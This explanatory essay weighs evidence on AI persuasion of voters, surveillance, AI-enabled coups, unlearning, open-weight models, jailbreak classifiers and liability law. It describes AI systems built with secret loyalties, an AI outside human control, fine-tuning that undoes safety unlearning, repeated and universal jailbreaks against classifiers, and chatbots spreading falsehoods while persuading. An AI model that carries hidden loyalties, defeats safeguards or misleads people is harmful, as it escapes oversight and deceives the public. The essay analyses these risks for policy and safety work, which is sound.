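The shifts among American voters were small but larger than those from ordinary campaigning. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points.

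The size of an effect also depends on the comparison. In Canada, people who had talked to the chatbot for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to his rival's chatbot. They were 5.0 points more likely to say so than they had been before the conversation. The larger figure also includes the effect of the rival's chatbot, which moved people the other way.

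The number of factual claims mattered most. In the *Science* study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked better than every other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts directly by telling some of their Canadian chatbots to avoid them. Stated support for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot arguing for him, but by only 2.5 points with the version that avoided facts.

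Much of AI's lead over people also comes from how much it writes. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly and beat them by 4.6 points. In a second round, the researchers coached the debaters for about eight hours and limited one version of the AI to human speed and message length. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

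Personalisation, which the chapter stresses, mattered far less. Giving the models information about a participant's views or background added only 0.43 points on average in the *Science* study. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 900-participant study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That would turn an even chance into about 64%. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much of the gain came from personalisation.

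Pushing the chatbots to make more claims also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims in the *Science* study were accurate, but in the most persuasive set-ups almost 30% were wrong. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped persuade people, since one model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Listeners also rarely noticed errors. In the contest with experts, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

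A propagandist may not need to lie, since a one-sided selection of true facts can also mislead. Persuasion also doesn't require the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues improved a small open-weight model by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. This supports the chapter's claim that persuasive AI could spread widely, although they also found that leading companies' advanced training methods could give those companies an advantage.

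People who change their opinions may not act on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. Telling the AI to argue with facts, which worked best for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. AI may therefore be as useful to a campaign for mobilising supporters as for converting opponents, though signing a petition takes very little effort.

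None of these experiments tests the chapter's claim about chatbot companions. The persuaders in the contest with experts were strangers to the people they talked to, and messages can be unusually persuasive within an existing relationship. A companion could also repeat its message every day, which might offset the fading of persuasion that the follow-up surveys measured.

### From a paid experiment to an election

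The effect on an election is roughly the share of voters who have such a conversation, multiplied by the immediate shift and by the fraction that lasts until polling day. If a chatbot reaches 5% of voters and moves them by 10 points, and a third of the effect lasts, the average shift across the electorate is 0.05 × 10 × 0.33, or about 0.17 points. That could matter in a very close race, but the rival campaign can use a chatbot too, and most people have no reason to spend ten minutes arguing with one.

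*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) bases its case against the alarm on this problem. It argues that false stories were already plentiful and few people wanted them, so a larger supply would not mean a larger audience. Better quality would not always help either, because a polished fake can look less authentic than a crude one. Tailored messages have little effect on people who never pay attention to them, and AI makes messages cheaper to write but not to deliver.

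The elections of 2024 mostly bore them out. In New Hampshire, up to 20,000 voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. But Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in the British, French and European elections it studied. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* adds that the alarm before the American vote rested on very little evidence. These findings rule out the upheaval some predicted, but an effect of a fifth of a point would not show up in election results.

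Covert influence operations also struggled to find an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five operations that used its models to write posts and comments. They were linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using the models. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, some political campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way conversations, the format that worked best in the *Science* study.

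Companies that run popular chatbots do not have the problem of reaching people. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections. They do so by choice, often with an open question. A company could influence them by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the model. This is the chapter's argument about control of trusted information, and the sceptics' point about distribution does little to weaken it.

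A case from May 2025 shows how easily this could happen. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, which means a single edit was enough to put political claims into its answers. People noticed within hours because the remarks were out of place. A slight slant in answers to political questions would be much harder to spot.

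The same abilities can also spread the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A later study, which Waldron describes, found that such arguments worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the content persuaded them rather than respect for machines. But other experiments have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories. Whether persuasive AI informs or deceives a society depends largely on who instructs it.

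In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a programme that funds his research, Hendrycks called disinformation concerning but said there were "more extreme forms of malicious use", such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The evidence supports ranking disinformation from outsiders below those dangers, but persuasion becomes more dangerous when the persuader also controls the police, the army or the main sources of news.

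### Surveillance, weapons and willing officials

Dictators have needed large numbers of informers, clerks, police officers and soldiers to control a population, and any of them might refuse an order, leak a secret or change sides. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" argues that AI removes this check. Software could sort through everyone's messages and movements, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, so an ever smaller group could control the population.

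The evidence is strongest for surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) combined records of facial recognition purchases by local governments in China with reports of protests. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology. Companies that won these contracts later developed more new products, including for commercial customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

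Other governments use similar tools. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom Moscow police traced with facial recognition after he protested alone and peacefully on the underground. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran was using facial recognition and drones to enforce its compulsory headscarf laws.

These cases show that AI helps existing authoritarian governments find and discourage opponents. They don't show that AI lets a ruler govern without officials, because people still have to make the arrests. They also don't show that AI turns democracies into dictatorships, since Russia, China and Iran were authoritarian before they adopted the technology.

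The argument about weapons and obedience is still a forecast. Its most detailed version is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They point out that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and describe how AI could remove that need. The head of a state or company could openly build AI systems that obey only them. Someone with access to the training process could give a system a secret loyalty, which it might keep when the armed forces adopt it. Or a few people at a leading AI company could keep its best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than anyone else.

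Their analysis is useful because it identifies steps that others could block, for instance by checking military systems for hidden loyalties before use. No one has yet carried out a coup this way, so the analysis rests on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups. It also assumes that armed forces will hand over enough of their work to AI that the remaining soldiers could not stop a takeover. If armed forces keep people in key roles, soldiers will retain much of their power to stop one.

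### Regimes, companies and values that last

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" next argues that AI could make a dictatorship last much longer, because a dictator's death has been a chance for change, whereas an AI would be hard to "kill" and could provide continuity. History suggests that this chance is smaller than the paper implies. In *When Dictators Die*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Since most regimes already survive a dictator's death, AI could add little stability at that point. It would matter more if it prevented the coups, uprisings and splits within the elite that bring down living dictators.

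It is also unclear whom the AI would obey after the ruler's death. If it obeys a successor, rivals can still fight over the succession. If it keeps following the dead ruler's wishes and nobody alive can change its instructions, the AI is outside human control, a problem the paper discusses under rogue AIs. No government has come close to either arrangement, so this claim is a forecast as well.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" predicts that AI will add to the power companies already have through lobbying. They could use it to manipulate customers into spending more, or to drown out citizens' voices in politics. The persuasion experiments show that the means to do this exist, and the Grok incident shows that a change inside one company can reach its users at once. Neither shows a company gaining lasting political control. Customers can switch to a rival chatbot, at least while there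 are several good ones, and governments can still regulate the companies.

The last claim is that AI could make moral errors permanent if it came to run much of society. AI systems have learned racist and sexist views from their training data, and developers have found such views hard to remove completely. The chapter imagines advanced AI trained in the 1960s, with moral errors that many people of the time would not have recognised. Today's systems may also contain errors that we can't see.

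The evidence here concerns whether AI systems are biased, not whether their values will become permanent. Developers replace their models every few months and can change how the new ones behave, so present values would become fixed only if someone gained the power to prevent further changes. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" suggests that AIs should keep learning as society's values develop. That helps in an open society, but if a ruler used persuasive AI to shape public opinion, the systems would learn the values the ruler had instilled in the public.

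In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers a permanent, expanding totalitarian state implausible but very serious if it occurred, and thinks a modest increase in authoritarian rule is more likely. He stresses that his ratings come from intuition, not rigorous analysis. The researchers in the expert survey he drew on also had little confidence in their own estimates, rating it at a median of 2 out of 7.

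### When protection against terrorists becomes control

The chapter connects this danger with the previous ones by warning that governments frightened of terrorists could overcorrect and entrench the minority they trust with AI. Martin describes a similar path, in which surveillance that is "genuinely necessary" to stop rogue actors is gradually used for other purposes.

Part of the problem is that attackers are so rare that even an accurate detection system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million are planning a mass attack, and an AI system correctly flags 99% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 plotters and about a million innocent people. To tell them apart, the authorities need more data and more intrusive checks, which would work just as well for finding journalists and members of the opposition.

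After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency began to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 an official oversight board found no case involving a threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, which shows that a democracy can reverse such measures. But the public debate that led to the reversal began because a contractor, Edward Snowden, gave secret documents to journalists. A surveillance system run mostly by AI would employ fewer people who could do the same.

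## Have the paper's proposed safeguards been adopted, and do they work?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes four safeguards against malicious use: biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous systems, research on detecting misuse, and legal liability for developers. By December 2026 the leading American AI companies had adopted parts of the first three for models that run on their own servers. Most of these protections stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Lawmakers have mostly asked large developers for disclosure and have rarely made them liable for harm.

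### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" proposes that developers of general-purpose AI either filter biological data out of the training set or remove biological abilities from the finished model. Removal, or "unlearning", alters a trained model's parameters so that it can no longer use the dangerous material it has learned.

Hendrycks later helped to develop a test and a method for unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, so the researchers could publish them safely. Their unlearning method retrains the model to minimise

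‖*h*(*d*) − *c*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*o*) − *h*₀(*o*)‖²

Here *h* is the model's internal activity, *h*₀ is the original model's activity, *d* is dangerous text and *o* is ordinary text. The first term pushes the activity on dangerous text towards a fixed random pattern, *c*, and the second keeps the activity on ordinary text close to the original model's. *α* sets the balance between the two. On a small open-weight model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The general knowledge score fell by only one point.

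But the knowledge often remains in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a later technique that also scrambles a model's response to dangerous text. The technique quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Someone who downloads an open-weight model could undo such a safeguard without any dangerous data, or even by accident.

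O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had removed biology relevant to weapons. A keyword list cleared more than 90% of documents without further review, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models still resisted learning the missing biology after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of it, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

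The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. Given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, they did well on questions they could not answer from memory. Adding the scrambling technique helped, but no defence held when the researchers combined further training with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without an AI. But reading a document would not replace the tutoring a capable model might offer, which multiple-choice questions don't test. The models were also small, and the longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors, far less effort than a state or a wealthy group could make.

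Hacking skill is harder to filter out than biological facts. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights in November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Filtering doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or fix it, and Moonshot sells its model to programmers.

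### Stopping a virus outside the computer

Anyone who wants to build a virus also needs DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that desktop synthesis machines could bypass this screening, but they don't include screening in their list of measures. The omission is surprising because screening can catch an attacker regardless of which AI model, if any, gave the advice.

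Screening of synthetic DNA sales in the United States has been largely voluntary. A 2024 federal framework tied it to research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked Congress to make screening compulsory, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Axios lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Meta's Alexandr Wang among the signatories. These companies have an interest in a rule that places the duty on another industry, but it could still be a good rule.

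The best evidence on whether screening works is encouraging but incomplete. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still function. Screening is also vulnerable to a single actor, a problem that recurs throughout the chapter. One supplier that doesn't check its orders can undermine the precautions of all the others, which is the main argument for making screening compulsory.

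Hendrycks and his co-authors list three defences that work after a pathogen is released: wastewater monitoring, far-ultraviolet light and better protective equipment. Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner is about 25 times smaller (2^(14/3) ≈ 25). Many American cities began to monitor wastewater during the COVID-19 pandemic, but mostly for known pathogens. Detecting a new virus requires broader sequencing, which costs more.

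Far-ultraviolet lamps kill airborne microbes at a wavelength that barely penetrates human skin. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) used them to reduce airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. Few buildings have such lamps, and the chamber test doesn't show how well they would work across a city. But lamps and masks also protect people from natural diseases, and using them doesn't require predicting who will attack.

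### Controlling who can use a model

Under structured access, people use a model only through a service its provider controls and never receive the model's parameters. The provider can refuse requests, keep records, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" proposes adding "know your customer" screening, similar to the identity checks banks carry out.

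For hacking, companies now do something close to this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws. Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with limited access, citing a US government request, and that Anthropic limited access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government intervention. Officials later allowed a limited return of the Mythos models, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

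Such checks should deter casual criminals, but their effect is hard to measure because an attacker who gives up leaves no record. They can also fail if a criminal takes over an approved customer's account.

The chapter also suggests limiting access to computing power, for example through export controls. The United States had already begun to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Fortune (2026) reports that this pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the lack of computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin notes. Either Moonshot got chips that the controls were meant to block, or it built a model close to the best American ones without them. The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies,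 but they can't stop a terrorist from downloading a model that someone else has trained.

The most demanding proposal would require developers to show that a model poses minimal risk before they publish its weights. An early version of the chapter, which Hendrycks posted online, required minimal risk of "serious harm". The final paper changed this to "catastrophic harm", a much easier standard to meet. A model that helps fraudsters might fail the early standard but meet the final one.

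No country has adopted the proposal in full. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, since it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, even if they publish the weights. The US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Three months behind

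The effect of restricting access to a model depends on how soon an unrestricted model can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of abilities. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind. On December 3, it was still the leading open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

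Epoch AI, a research group, finds a somewhat longer delay, averaging four months since January 2026. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a delay of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI warns that this does not show whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability. If the delay did hold, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's attack on AISI's hardened network by the middle of 2027.

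These models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. In a later joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. K3 was still much less capable than the best American models, reaching step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for them.

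Restricting access to Anthropic's models still gives defenders time before open-weight models catch up, and its value depends on how they use that time. AISI treats this delay as a chance for them to prepare by using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Three months is enough to fix a lot of software, though not the systems of every hospital or water company, and it is much too short to equip buildings against a pandemic. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that it no longer makes much sense to argue over who may use Anthropic's models.

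Z.ai tried a compromise in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. The model scored 84.5% on a test of its ability to find known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first gave selected security partners access, then released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. The delay helps those partners, but many other organisations take longer than two weeks to install an update.

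There is also a good case for open release. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending data to a company, adapt it to their work, and rely on it because no provider can change or withdraw it. Some safety experiments, including some of AISI's, require access to model weights. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on their phones without a signal.

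None of these uses needs a model that can break into a hardened network, so the proposed test would do least harm where the case for open release is strongest. The burden of proof is a problem, however, because testers might always have missed a dangerous ability. A strict regulator could therefore block almost any release, while a lenient one would approve models whose dangers appear later, when nobody can recall the copies. Open release also limits the concentration of power that the chapter warns about, because a company or government can't easily cut people off from a model they have already downloaded.

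### Catching misuse as it happens

Since some attackers will get past any restriction, Hendrycks and his co-authors call for research on "adversarially robust anomaly detection". An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, such as a new kind of disinformation campaign. It is adversarially robust if it still works when attackers try to fool it.

AI companies have put most of their effort into a related tool, the classifier, which checks text for particular kinds of harm. One classifier checks the user's request, another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, and either can stop the conversation. A user who tricks the chatbot must still get past the classifiers.

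Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model produce thousands of examples, and trained classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. A later version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and needed far less extra computing power.

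Even with a block rate of 95.6%, attackers may succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.956^10, or about 36%. In practice, repeated attempts resemble one another, which lowers this probability, and they give the provider more chances to notice and ban the user. A universal method, one that works for every question, would be more useful to an attacker than many lucky attempts. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal method.

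A service that receives 100 million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 380,000 of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, or 50,000 at 0.05%. Biologists and security researchers would be affected most, since their questions look most like an attacker's. Providers can give them a separate approved route, but that again requires customer checks.

Classifiers inspect one conversation at a time, and an attacker can spread a project over many innocent-looking requests. Finding that pattern requires records of what each user has done over weeks, so better detection means more monitoring. Detection can also come too late, as it did for the organisations that a criminal extorted using Claude Code in 2025. With open-weight models, an attacker can run the model privately, where the developer can't inspect conversations, and leave out the classifier.

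### Making developers pay for harm

The chapter's last proposal is to make AI companies legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Ordinary negligence law requires a victim to show that the company was careless, but under strict liability the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Strict liability is meant to give a company a reason to prevent harm to strangers. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $25 million of harm a year on average. A company that would have to pay for the disaster saves money on average by adopting the measure, while one that would pay nothing loses $10 million a year. Courts also wouldn't have to decide how careful an AI developer should be, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. Insurers would charge risky developers more,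 so the price of an AI service would come closer to its full cost to society.

Legal liability works badly for the largest disasters because bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, and so limits what it would spend on prevention. If a company with $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion pandemic, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse, and that developers be required to carry insurance.

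Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim must still prove that the AI contributed to the harm. After a biological attack, the victim would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded with a search engine, and controlled experiments have not settled whether that would be enough. Courts are also reluctant to blame a manufacturer for a customer's deliberate crime, and critics ask why AI companies should be liable when search engines and scientific journals would not be. Because developers don't receive all the benefits of a useful model, making them pay for all the damage it causes could discourage releases that would do more good than harm.

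Hendrycks and his co-authors offer strict liability only as an example. They say that any liability system should at least cover harms that companies "could have averted through more careful development, testing, or standards", which is close to a negligence standard.

California came close to adopting the paper's proposal to make AI developers legally liable. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those who didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and later laws require less of developers.

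| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care, safety plans and the ability to shut a model down |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
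| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar disclosure, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Easier proof for victims of careless developers |

These state laws impose small fines for breaking their rules. In New York, the fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, and the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). An earlier version of the New York bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. Illinois goes furthest, with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

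The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's carelessness had caused the harm, but it would not have imposed strict liability. A revised EU directive on defective products does impose strict liability, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must still prove a defect, which would be hard if an attacker had misused a chatbot that otherwise worked as intended.

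If a company publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, a victim's lawyer can use the framework as evidence of carelessness. An auditor can find the same failure before anyone is hurt. But none of the state laws in force or about to take effect makes developers bear the full cost of a disaster, which was the point of the paper's liability proposal.

### Who the safeguards restrain

Shlegeris objected that measures against terrorists do little against powerful insiders, and this applies to most of the safeguards that governments and companies have adopted. Filtering, customer checks and classifiers restrain users but not the people who run the systems. Restricted access gives power to those who decide who gets access, and in 2026 they increasingly included the US government.

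The new state laws restrain companies somewhat. Audits give outsiders a view of what a developer is doing, and California's whistleblower protections make it riskier for a few executives to use a powerful model in secret. But these laws target private developers and do little about a government that misuses AI. The democratically accountable body that Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for does not exist. Private companies own the most capable models, and officials have negotiated access to some of them case by case.

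In the paper's ideal scenario, society also guards the knowledge behind dangerous abilities as closely as nuclear secrets, which is hard to imagine while open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Customer checks and classifiers fit poorly with the scenario's minimal monitoring, because they leave providers with records of who asked what, which a government could demand in order to suppress dissent. Wastewater monitoring, clean air and protective equipment fit much better, because they limit the damage from an attack without identifying anyone, and a government can't easily use them against its opponents.
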